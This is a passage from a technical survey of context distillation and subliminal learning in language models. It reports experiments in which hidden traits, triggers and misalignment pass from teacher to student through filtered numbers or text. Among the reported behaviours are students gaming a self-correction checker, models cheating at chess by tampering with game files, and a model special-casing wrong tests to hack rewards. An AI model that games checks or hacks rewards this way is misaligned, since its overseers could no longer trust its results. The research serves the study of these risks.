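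A student with 0.6 billion parameters appeared to improve on two measures, but neither gain held up when Sadasivan checked it. The student's score on a coding test had risen from 14.6% to 29.9%, and a judge had rated it far higher for awareness of its own limits. The coding test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. With twice the space, the untrained model scored 36% and the student 28%. Sadasivan blames the student's long preambles, but this doesn't fit the results, since the extra space helped the untrained model and not the student. The judge had counted the student's hedging phrases as good calibration whether or not they were appropriate. Under identical conditions, the student scored 12.1 out of 25 and the untrained model 12.4.

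In the most revealing test, the student was told that its first answer was wrong. It had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", which would have satisfied a checker looking for signs of self-correction, but it then found the right answer only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

Larger students did no better. A model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding evaluation, fairly clearly because 89% of the teachers' responses were essays rather than code. A Gemma model with about 2.3 billion parameters was trained on correct answers about French cooking, but its coverage of the required facts fell from 45% to 38%. Sadasivan's explanation is that the style was much easier to learn because it was the same in every example, while the facts differed.

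Model size may well explain part of these results. Before training, the Gemma model sounded confident in 91% of its cooking answers, whether they were right or wrong. A simple classifier that read the model's final internal state couldn't predict which new answers were correct. If a model has no usable internal signal of when it is wrong, no loss can train it to express doubt at the right moments. The classifier was weak, though, and might have missed such a signal.

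The teachers may also have been too different from the students. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared teachers for small models on question-answering tasks by how well each teacher's gradient aligned with a useful direction. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, a copy of the student given a correct solution scored two to three times higher than larger outside models. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an outside teacher with 8 billion parameters scored best on one of the tasks. Sadasivan's smallest student was trained only on text from large outside teachers, without their probabilities.

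Three explanations remain for the same failure: the students were small, they trained on text they had not written, and the loss used only sampled tokens. Sadasivan varied only the students' size, and only within a narrow range. The same recipe did no better with 1.7 billion parameters than with 0.6 billion, but no student had more than about 2.3 billion. None of the students learned from the teachers' probabilities or from their own responses scored by a teacher. A more telling experiment would use the same small model as both student and prompted teacher, with a context that asks the teacher to check its work. It would first measure whether the context makes the teacher any better at catching mistakes, because a teacher that only says "let me reconsider" more often has no checking habit to distil.

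## Experiments in which the training text never shows the trait

Sadasivan's student models picked up the phrase "let me reconsider" but did not learn to reconsider. In several other experiments, students could not copy such phrases because the researchers removed every visible sign of the trait from the training text. For example, a teacher might have the system prompt "If you are not sure of an answer, say so" but write only lists of numbers. If a student trained on those lists later says it is unsure of the date of a village church, it must have learned to do so from the teacher's choice of numbers or the probabilities the teacher assigned to them, since the lists contained no hedging phrases to copy.

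Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a trait that its training text never shows. Experiments of this kind make the losses easier to compare, because a student that gets a poor signal can't make up for it by copying the wording. They are less useful for measuring how broad the acquired trait is. A student that names cats as its favourite animal has learned something the text didn't show, but the change may be very narrow.

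### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), using a prompted teacher and sampled-text training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their procedure, which has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
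3. A filter discards every reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. The student, which is the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining replies and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Some students came to prefer cats and answered in a matching style ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!"). Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5 7B, an open model. Students also inherited harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and written reasoning.

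*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to cats that any capable model could detect, Qwen should have picked it up too. The failure suggests that the signal depends on something the teacher and the student share.

### Why a shared starting point helps

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains this. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher will, under suitable conditions, move in the teacher's direction when it trains on the teacher's outputs.

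A short version of the argument works for the forward KL. Let the student's parameters be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change from fine-tuning. At some position in the text, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about $x = J\delta$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one training step changes the student's parameters by

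$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}(q-p)$$

where $q$ and $p$ are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. To first order,

$$\delta\cdot\Delta \;\approx\; \eta\sum_a p_a\,(x_a-\bar{x})^2, \qquad \bar{x}=\sum_a p_a x_a$$

The sum is a variance, so it can't be negative, and the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If $\delta$ was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a loss for naming cats, the student's step lowers that loss too, although the student never trains on it. This holds whatever the text is about, but the student moves less on text where fine-tuning hardly changed the teacher's probabilities, because the variance is small there. The reverse KL gives the same step to first order, so the choice of divergence should make little difference when the teacher is very close to the student.

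This argument assumes that the teacher's parameters differ slightly from the student's. A prompted teacher has the same parameters as the student, so $\delta$ is zero and the argument doesn't strictly apply, even to Cloud and colleagues' own experiment with cats. It would apply if a system prompt worked much like a small change to the parameters. One current explanation is similar. It treats the system prompt as a steering vector that training then builds into the student.

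### A preference that depends on the system prompt

Nief and colleagues found that the acquired preference can be strangely narrow. They took numbers from a prompted teacher that loved wolves and trained students on them under different system prompts. One was Qwen's default, which names the model as Qwen and its maker as Alibaba Cloud. Another named it as ChatGPT, and a third was empty. This table shows the percentage of answers containing "wolf", which was 8.9% before training:

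| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

Both large effects vanish when the test prompt differs from the training prompt. A preference that depends on one line of text about the model's name is a poor example of a disposition, even though the training text never showed the preference. Developers who distil a context usually remove it for training but keep other fixed text, such as a default system prompt, so they would need to test the student without that text as well.

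The size of the adapter also mattered. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when all the model's parameters were trained. Nief and colleagues go too far when they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA on this basis, because Tang and colleagues later produced it in a much smaller model by training all the parameters with plain gradient descent.

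The best sampling temperature also varied by animal. Always taking the teacher's most likely token worked best for cats, while a higher temperature was better for eagles. Nief and colleagues suggest that a confident change in the teacher shows up in its top choice, whereas a change spread over several numbers shows up only when sampling includes less likely tokens. If so, no single temperature will preserve every trait in sampled text.

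The student may also end up near the teacher's trait without reaching it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, prompted teachers with one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals. They measured how training on a teacher with trait $z$ changed the student's probability of naming trait $z'$:

$$T(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\log\frac{p_z(z'\mid u)}{p_0(z'\mid u)}\right]$$

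Here $u$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?", $p_0$ is the model before training and $p_z$ is the student afterwards. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. With 30 candidates, chance would give about 870, so the transfer was somewhat specific, but most of what transferred was common to a group of related traits. The gains clustered among related traits with sampled-text training and also with distribution matching, despite its richer targets. The related traits rose together early in training, and the teacher's trait separated from them later.

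### Three ways to learn from a harmful teacher

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete comparison of training methods. Its teachers were fine-tuned and had no special context. Each teacher trained on 4,100 harmful responses of one kind, such as dangerous medical advice. The twelve kinds combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). The student was the original model, which was mostly safe.

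Askin and colleagues compared three training methods on 240 harmless requests covering 29 subjects. Sampled-text training used up to five of the teacher's responses to each request. Distribution matching used forward KL on the same responses. On-policy training used a reverse KL estimated from the student's own tokens.

Before the two off-policy runs, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each of the teacher's responses out of 100, once for safety and helpfulness and once for coherence, and removed those below 60 on either score. In the final tests, a response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for safety and helpfulness.

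The original Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time, and four of its harmful teachers averaged 83.3%. Their students fell in between. Askin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with mathematics problems as the training prompts:

| Training | Misaligned after ordinary requests | Misaligned after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Full distribution on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
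| On-policy scoring | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With ordinary requests, sampled-text training closed about two thirds of the gap between the original model and the teacher, on-policy scoring closed about 79%, and distribution matching closed about 85%. The order of the last two is uncertain, because averaged over all twelve kinds of teacher, on-policy scoring was slightly ahead of distribution matching for Llama and OLMo 3 7B and slightly behind for Qwen3 14B. Sampled-text training came last for all three models, by 9 to 13 points. Its results had levelled off by the second of three passes through the data, so too little training doesn't explain the shortfall.

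Part of the shortfall is probably noise, since the students saw at most 1,200 responses. The filter may account for more of it, because it changed the target of sampled-text training by removing the responses in which the teacher's harmful tendency was most obvious. Distribution matching partly undid the filtering. Halfway through a harmless answer about back pain, for example, the teacher's probabilities would still have shown how close it was to recommending something dangerous, so the loss may have conveyed the trait even though the text didn't show it.

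With on-policy scoring, a student that occasionally writes something harmful could learn to do so more often, because the teacher rates those tokens highly. Askin and colleagues tested this by having Gemini check each student response during training and remove the harmful ones before each update. The filter kept 80% to 85% of responses. After three passes, the filtered students were misaligned 39.6% (Llama), 37.6% (Qwen) and 33.8% (OLMo) of the time, compared with 39.3%, 36.8% and 34.4% for unfiltered students trained at the same learning rate. The openly harmful responses therefore contributed almost nothing to the misalignment, and the students acquired the trait from the teacher's scores on acceptable text.

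### Changing the text and keeping the teacher

The mathematics runs transferred much less of the trait than the runs on ordinary requests, even though they used 6.25 times as many responses and about twice as many training steps. Their students still ended well above the original model's 6.7%. A harmful teacher and a safe one would choose different words in only a few places in a worked algebra solution, and the variance in the derivation above measures this difference in word choice.

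Askin and colleagues report both the 31.8% in the table and 28.0% for what looks like the same condition, except that the first run used 7,500 problems and the second used 2,000. Most of the gap comes from the teacher with bad sports advice, whose students scored 38.8% in the first run and 26.8% in the second. Small differences between the mathematics results, such as 25.6% against 24.5%, therefore mean little.

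In the smaller run they also replaced the teacher's solutions with the correct reference solutions from the dataset. A student that learned the harmful teacher's probabilities on these solutions was misaligned 21.8% of the time. The teacher had no part in writing them, so the student can't have picked up the trait from the text. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a similar result when they used prompted teachers to teach facts, where text about other subjects gave about three quarters of the benefit of a definition.

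Several other runs kept the full-distribution loss and the teacher fixed and varied which model wrote the responses. Text written once by the original safe model worked about as well as the harmful teacher's own text. Text from a different model family worked slightly less well, lowering a Qwen student's rate from 62.4% to 59.9% or 58.9%. The source of the text therefore hardly mattered once the student had the teacher's full probabilities, which fits Piskorz and colleagues' finding that the forward KL is insensitive to it.

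To find out whether the teacher or the text decides which harmful habit the student acquires, Askin and colleagues combined two harmful models in all four ways. One had learned to tutor badly in medicine and the other to summarise badly in sport. Each row gives a Qwen student's rate of misalignment on four kinds of request:

| Teacher supplying the probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
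|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

Rows with the same teacher show nearly the same results, whichever model wrote the text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher sets the direction of the transfer and the data control how much is transferred.

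The opposite experiment paired openly harmful text with a safe teacher. The students were models that sampled-text training had made harmful, and the text was 800 of the examples from that training. Learning the safe teacher's probabilities on these examples cut Llama's misalignment from 75.3% to 3.3% and Qwen's from 70.1% to 0.4%, so here the choice of loss reversed the effect of the text. When given a dangerous answer, a safe model still gives some probability to words that would correct or soften it, and the student learns from those probabilities even though the words never appear in the text.

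For context distillation, this suggests that a developer who matches full probabilities needn't worry much about whether each response displays the trait. But Askin and colleagues used only fine-tuned teachers, which are the kind the theorem describes. Nobody has yet run the same grid with prompted teachers. A context may affect a page of algebra less than a parameter change does, particularly if the context is about how to talk to users.

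### Animal names in the probabilities

Tang and colleagues measured how much of the trait a student picks up from the teacher's probabilities when the training text never shows it. Most of their models had only 160 million parameters and had never been tuned for chat. They gave the teacher a preference by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents in which people love bears more than any other animal. The student then continued the openings of ordinary documents, and the loss at every position was the reverse KL between student and teacher over the whole vocabulary. They removed any text that mentioned bears or associated words.

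The student came to prefer bears more than a control student did, even though its training text never showed this preference. The control student's teacher had read documents without animals. Repeating a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of using 20,000. On-policy distribution matching also needed fewer steps than training on sampled text made up of numbers. Tang and colleagues ran that number training with teachers fine-tuned on questions about favourite animals.

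In further runs, Tang and colleagues switched to the forward KL and kept only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. The teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. They then removed 43 animal-name tokens from the teacher's and student's probabilities before computing the loss. Transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. Almost none remained when the student was a larger model, with 410 million parameters. Much of the seemingly subliminal transfer was therefore ordinary learning from the word "bear", which was missing from the text but still present in the targets.

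A prompted teacher could leak in the same way. If the system prompt asks for candour, the teacher gives some probability to "I'm not certain" at the start of an answer that goes on to be confident. The student learns from that probability even if a filter removes every hedged answer. This helps a developer who wants the trait, but an experiment with filtered text and full probabilities can't by itself show whether the student has learned a disposition or a set of stock phrases.

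Keeping only the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens at each position transferred more of the preference than keeping the whole vocabulary. On the mountain question, however, truncation weakened the context's influence. Truncation exaggerates the teacher's top few tokens and suppresses the rest, so its effect depends on whether the trait's tokens are among those top few. Training with a single token per position badly damaged the models.

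Tang and colleagues also challenge the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. They retrained versions of the same small model to vary the initial parameters and the order of the training data separately. With sampled numbers and identical models, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial parameters and the data order differed, 19% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few gained far more, up to 61 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures.

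The teacher and student don't have to start from the same model, but transfer is much stronger when they do. Many of the strongest transfers between different models also came after long training that had damaged the student's command of language. With on-policy distribution matching, identical models had no consistent advantage over different ones, probably because a word like "bear" means the same thing to any student. Cloud and colleagues may have seen no transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen because the student had only numbers to learn from, not words.

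They also drew numbers at random, matching only how often the biased teacher used each number at the start of a reply. These artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in the small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. In GPT-4.1 nano, Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect. The signal seems to depend on the frequencies of the numbers in some models and on their order in others.

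Second, teachers with the same preference didn't transmit it equally well. When the statements about bears came at the start of the synthetic documents instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the bias. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. How a teacher acquired a trait evidently affects what it passes on, which is another reason not to assume that a prompted teacher will behave like a fine-tuned one.

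### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits more complex than a favourite animal, again without prompted teachers. In the hardest case, the teacher had to learn an arbitrary numerical rule, set by a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turned four whole numbers into four others. They fine-tuned the teacher, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs ($R^2$ = 0.92).

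The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. A filter removed digits and every word connected with the task. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and applied the same filter to those tokens. A second student trained only on the sampled tokens. Both were fresh copies of the original model:

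| | $R^2$ | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | not measurable | 0.1% |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 | 100% |
| Student, top 32 probabilities | 0.38 | 100% |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 | – |
| Teacher | 0.92 | – |

The student trained on probabilities learned part of the rule from word lists. The student trained on sampled tokens learned only to reply with four whole numbers, which is odd because its training text contained no digits. The first student's result is less secure than it looks, because when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks, those students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below a linear formula. They outperformed the formula on one of the four outputs, so they probably learned some of the more complicated part of the rule too.

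Sampled text was enough to transfer a skill that the student already partly had. Qwen3.6 correctly counted the letters in a list of words 27.3% of the time. A student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions reached 44.1%, or 59.8% when the adapters in both teacher and student covered only the attention layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The skill did not transfer to a different model, Nemotron 3 Nano, although Nemotron could learn it through direct training.

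No system prompt the team tried could produce either skill. Even with a full description of the random network's structure, the model's errors were more than twice as large as they would have been if it had always given the average answer. The best instructions for counting letters raised accuracy only to 29.8%. Neither skill could therefore be distilled from a context, so these experiments are more useful as evidence about the loss. Training on full probabilities can teach a detailed rule through unrelated text, while training on a similar number of sampled tokens can reinforce what the student can nearly do already.

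A third experiment shows that the gap between the two losses can be a matter of quantity. The teachers were fine-tuned to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students learned from the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences, and the loss covered only the 29 tokens that can occur in such sequences, which excluded any French words. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never for prompts with men's names or no name. The rate for names outside the teachers' training data was 20.2%. The teachers' own rate was about 95%.

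Another student, trained on sampled tokens, learned the same rule but needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because this student's teacher was steered and its adapter was of a different kind. Still, a gap of this kind is to be expected, because sampled text is noisy.

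The trait in the last of these experiments is the closest to a disposition. A steering vector made Qwen3.6-27B cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files, and this teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences. Three students learned to match the teacher's probabilities, again over number tokens only. When they later played against a chess program too strong to beat fairly, they tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%. Each of the three students played only 64 games, but their rates were similar (50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5%).

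Cheating at chess with software tools is very different from continuing a list of numbers, so the students had clearly acquired a tendency that could appear in a different kind of task. The teacher was steered, and the loss used the teacher's probabilities. It is an open question whether a system prompt that encourages cheating would affect a list of numbers in the same way.

### Honest answers written under a context that encourages cheating

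*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) is much closer to ordinary context distillation, because the teacher was prompted, the student trained on sampled text, and the responses were about the subject of the context. The teacher and student were both GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which the team counted as a hack.

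The system prompt used as the context told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time. The team sampled ten responses to each problem, kept only the honest ones, filtered them again with a second model and inspected them by hand. That left 146 responses, all ending in an honest solution.

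Fine-tuning on these responses with the system prompt still in place made the model hack less. Fine-tuning on the same responses without the system prompt made it hack significantly more than before training. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems. A developer who kept only the good answers from a bad context and distilled them would have made the model worse.

This text hinted at the trait more than a list of numbers would. The responses included the model's reasoning, and half of them mentioned the test cases. About a third stated an intention to pass the tests, and a fifth noted that one test was wrong. In one response, the model considered adding a special condition for the incorrect cases and then wrote the correct function. Its answer was honest, but its reasoning showed that the system prompt had made it preoccupied with the tests. The student trained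 on these responses without the system prompt, so it learned to be preoccupied with the tests even without that prompt.

The team checked whether the effect was subliminal by training other OpenAI models on the same responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often before this training. In every model, though, it ended higher than after training with the system prompt in place. A hidden signal that affected only GPT-4o-mini would not explain the results in the other models, so at least part of the effect came through the visible reasoning. The team thinks part of it may also be subliminal, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

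Training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, would help separate the two parts. Several readers of the post proposed this, and the team agreed it would be valuable. One reader also suggested that the filter biased the data by removing the problems on which hacking comes naturally and leaving responses in which the model talks about hacking but has no good opportunity to do it. Choosing from ten responses per problem reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

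The experiment is small and covers one kind of task, but it shows that filtering responses by their outcome doesn't remove the context's influence. Developers can also benefit from that influence. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, a follow-up, describes a more general form of context distillation in which the developer can either remove the context for training or replace it. The model writes its responses under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under a context that encourages it. This makes the model less likely to exploit flaws in a task's specification.

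## Experiments that vary the training prompts

Changing the training prompts can affect a student more than changing the loss does. Askin and colleagues, who used fine-tuned teachers, found that switching the prompts from ordinary requests to mathematics problems reduced misalignment by more than twice as much as any change of loss. The training prompts probably matter even more with a prompted teacher, because the teacher differs from the student only where the context changes its answer.

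### Where training prompts come from

Askell and colleagues used ordinary corpus text as prompts, but most later teams use queries. The easiest source of queries is the inputs of a task. For its medical and safety system prompts, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* used exam questions and posts from hate-speech datasets. This works when the context is about a single task, but a description of a character has no task, so someone has to write queries for it.

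Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, point out that context distillation needs no outside data, since the loss is an average over queries and the prompted model can generate both the queries and the answers. *SIEVE* (2026) starts from three example queries and generates many more. For each query, the teacher's prompt includes only the parts of the context that apply, and the student learns to match the teacher's full probabilities. Students based on Qwen3-8B improved as the amount of generated data grew, until they roughly matched or outperformed the same model with the context in its prompt. Because the query determines which parts of the context apply, the student can in principle learn which instructions to follow.

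It also matters whether the model sees the context while it writes the queries. If it sees the system prompt "If you are not sure of an answer, say so", it will probably write questions about obscure topics, such as village churches and minor medieval battles. Without the prompt, it will tend to write everyday questions that it can answer easily, and the system prompt will change few of those answers. Maiya and colleagues used both kinds of query, combining general prompts from the existing LIMA dataset with new ones relevant to each constitution, but didn't compare different mixtures.

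### How much a prompt can teach

A developer can measure how much the context matters for a training prompt $x$ before any training takes place. The original model $p_0$ reads the same response $y$ twice, with the context $C$ and without it, and the software adds up the divergences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid C,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

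If the prompted teacher writes $y$, $d(x)$ is the forward KL between whole responses. If the unprompted model writes $y$, $d(x)$ measures what the disagreement would be at the first step of on-policy training.

The table covers three questions under the same system prompt: the earlier examples of the church and the mountain, and a new one about the capital of France. For the new question, suppose that the teacher's first token is "Paris" 99.8% of the time and "I" 0.2% of the time, and that these rates are 99.9% and 0.1% for the unprompted model. The table covers only the first token, and its last column gives the number of sampled answers needed for odds of 20 to 1 that they came from the teacher.

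| Question | Divergence (nats) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Year the church was finished | 0.79 | 4 |
| Height of the mountain | 0.057 | 52 |
| Capital of France | 0.0004 | 7,700 |

The student learns almost nothing about the system prompt from the question about France. But a student trained only on obscure questions could learn either of two rules that fit the data equally well. It could learn to express doubt when it is unsure, or to open most answers with "I'm not certain". These rules lead to different answers only on questions that the model can answer confidently.

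The question about France therefore becomes useful later in training. Suppose training on obscure questions has led the student to start its answer to any question with "I" 60% of the time. Its divergence from the teacher on the capital of France is now 0.90 nats, higher than the church question's was at the start, and the gradient pushes the student back towards "Paris". Removing every prompt with a low $d(x)$ before training would have prevented this correction.

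A prompt with high divergence isn't always useful for training either. Song and Zheng add that the teacher's guidance on the prompt must be reliable. A context can have side effects, such as the needless refusals that Wen and colleagues traced to their safety constitution. A prompt that brought out a side effect would have high divergence, and training on it would pass the side effect on to the student.

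### Choosing prompts by disagreement

Tests of this kind of selection come from ordinary distillation, with trained teachers and no special context. In *DeltaPrompts*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled a 235-billion-parameter vision-language model into an 8-billion-parameter one. They sampled 16 answers per question from each model on 139,000 questions about charts and documents. For up to 69% of the questions, the two models gave the same distribution of final answers.

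They then trained students on sets of 500 to 10,000 questions, either with or without disagreement, and matched the sets for diversity. Training on 500 questions of either kind raised the average score by about one point. Increasing the number of questions without disagreement to 10,000 gave almost no further improvement, while adding more questions with disagreement kept helping. However, the questions with disagreement were up to 29% less diverse than the original pool, because they came from a narrower range of the student's failures.

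Jung and colleagues compared only final answers, because differences in phrasing can dominate a comparison of whole responses. This would be a mistake for many contexts. For example, "1874" and "probably 1874, though I'm not certain" give the same final answer, so their measure would classify the church question as useless. Distilling a manner of speaking requires comparing tokens, where differences in phrasing can again dominate.

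Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, scored tokens and went a step further by training a model to write questions with high scores. Their score for a position $t$ in the student's response is

$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the forward KL over the two models' most likely tokens, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega_t$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's most likely tokens. They include $\omega_t$ because their loss covers only those tokens and can't directly use a disagreement about any others. They also penalised long responses and repetitive questions.

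In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics averaged 48.4% on six mathematics tests, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.7% before training. On-policy distillation raised the student's average to 41.1% with questions the student had written, 43.0% with real questions, 44.1% with real questions filtered by divergence, and 46.2% with the optimised questions.

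The factor $\omega_t$ would work badly for a context that introduces something new. In the earlier example, the teacher gives the assistant's new name a probability of 0.9, but the name would almost certainly not be among the student's most likely tokens, so $\omega_t$ could be at most 0.1. The prompt "What is your name?" would therefore score poorly at the position where the context matters most. The factor would do little harm for a habit such as hedging, which the student already has to some degree.

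A third team found no benefit from selection. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing a few mathematics problems for on-policy distillation. Random choice gave the best average over four tests, 37.7% with 8 problems and 37.6% with 48. Choosing by disagreement between teacher and student gave 36.9% and 37.0%, and choosing problems with diverse meanings gave 37.5% and 36.7%. These gaps are small, and the selective methods had only one set of problems each, so the results don't show that selection hurts.

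The conflict with *DeltaPrompts* may be smaller than it looks. Excluding questions that carry no signal is different from preferring those that carry the most, and a long mathematical solution nearly always contains some disagreement. Context distillation is probably closer to the *DeltaPrompts* setting, because the teacher and student start as the same model and a system prompt about a rare situation may not change the teacher's answers to most random queries. I expect removing some of those queries to help, provided enough remain to keep the student from overdoing the trait.

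### Varied questions about one document

The best evidence with prompted teachers comes from *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), which used documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens as contexts. When a model reads a document, it stores vectors called keys and values, which it then uses to generate text. *Cartridges* trained a much smaller set of these vectors, called a Cartridge, to stand in for the document, and left the model's parameters unchanged. The student was the model with the Cartridge, and the teacher was the same model with part of the document in its prompt.

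Training directly on the document's text produced a Cartridge that had memorised it almost perfectly but did badly on most other kinds of question. The team's alternative, called self-study, has four steps:

1. The software picks a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. One copy of the model reads the passage and a seed prompt, such as a request to ask a question about the text, and writes a query.
3. A second copy reads the passage and the query, but not the seed prompt, and answers.
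4. The student, which doesn't see the passage, learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole exchange, using the forward KL.

The five kinds of seed prompt asked for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or something creative. None mentioned the subject of any document. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared this variety with a single general seed prompt and, separately, compared distribution matching with ordinary next-token training on the same synthetic conversations. In one test, the model translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, after learning from a textbook about it. The translations were scored with chrF, which measures how much their characters overlap with those of a reference translation. Another test, LongHealth, consisted of questions about medical records.

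| Change | Kalamang (chrF) | LongHealth (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| One seed prompt to five kinds | 24.1 to 32.0 | 43.6 to 48.4 |
| Next-token training to distribution matching | 24.9 to 33.5 | up 3.7 points |

Varying the queries thus helped about as much as improving the loss. The team compared the seed prompts over the same training steps, so the gain didn't come from more data. The five kinds of seed prompt may have helped by making some queries more relevant, rather than by adding variety as such. For example, a model that reads a Kalamang textbook and has to think of a practical use will sometimes ask for a translation, which is what the test required. The five kinds of prompt brought no significant benefit on a third test, QASPER, and Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that its questions needed less reasoning.

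These results concern knowledge of a document rather than a disposition, but the method would carry over easily to dispositions. A developer with a system prompt about uncertainty could have the model write training prompts that include factual questions, coding tasks, requests for advice and jobs that involve deleting files, then compare a student trained on them with one trained on factual questions alone.

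### From one domain to others

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads when all the training prompts come from one domain. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on written answers that showed one of two traits, either giving unsafe advice or agreeing with whatever the user believed. For the unsafe-advice trait, the training questions were about either medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, computer security, home repairs and social life.

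The rate of the trait in a new domain followed the rate in the training domain closely:

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{train}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it stretches differences between rates close to 0% or 100%. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If the rate for medical advice were 90%, the rate for home repairs would be 61%.

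Different models mostly fell on the same line for a given pair of domains, but the line differed between pairs. For medicine and home repairs, a single line explained 97% of the variation after the transformation. Predictions were less accurate for models not used to fit the line, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for the agreeable persona and 0.67 for the unsafe one. In 7 of 50 tests on the unsafe persona, the prediction was worse than using the new model's own average.

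Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope. These included learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), adapter rank and the number of training examples. Weaker settings reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the trait.

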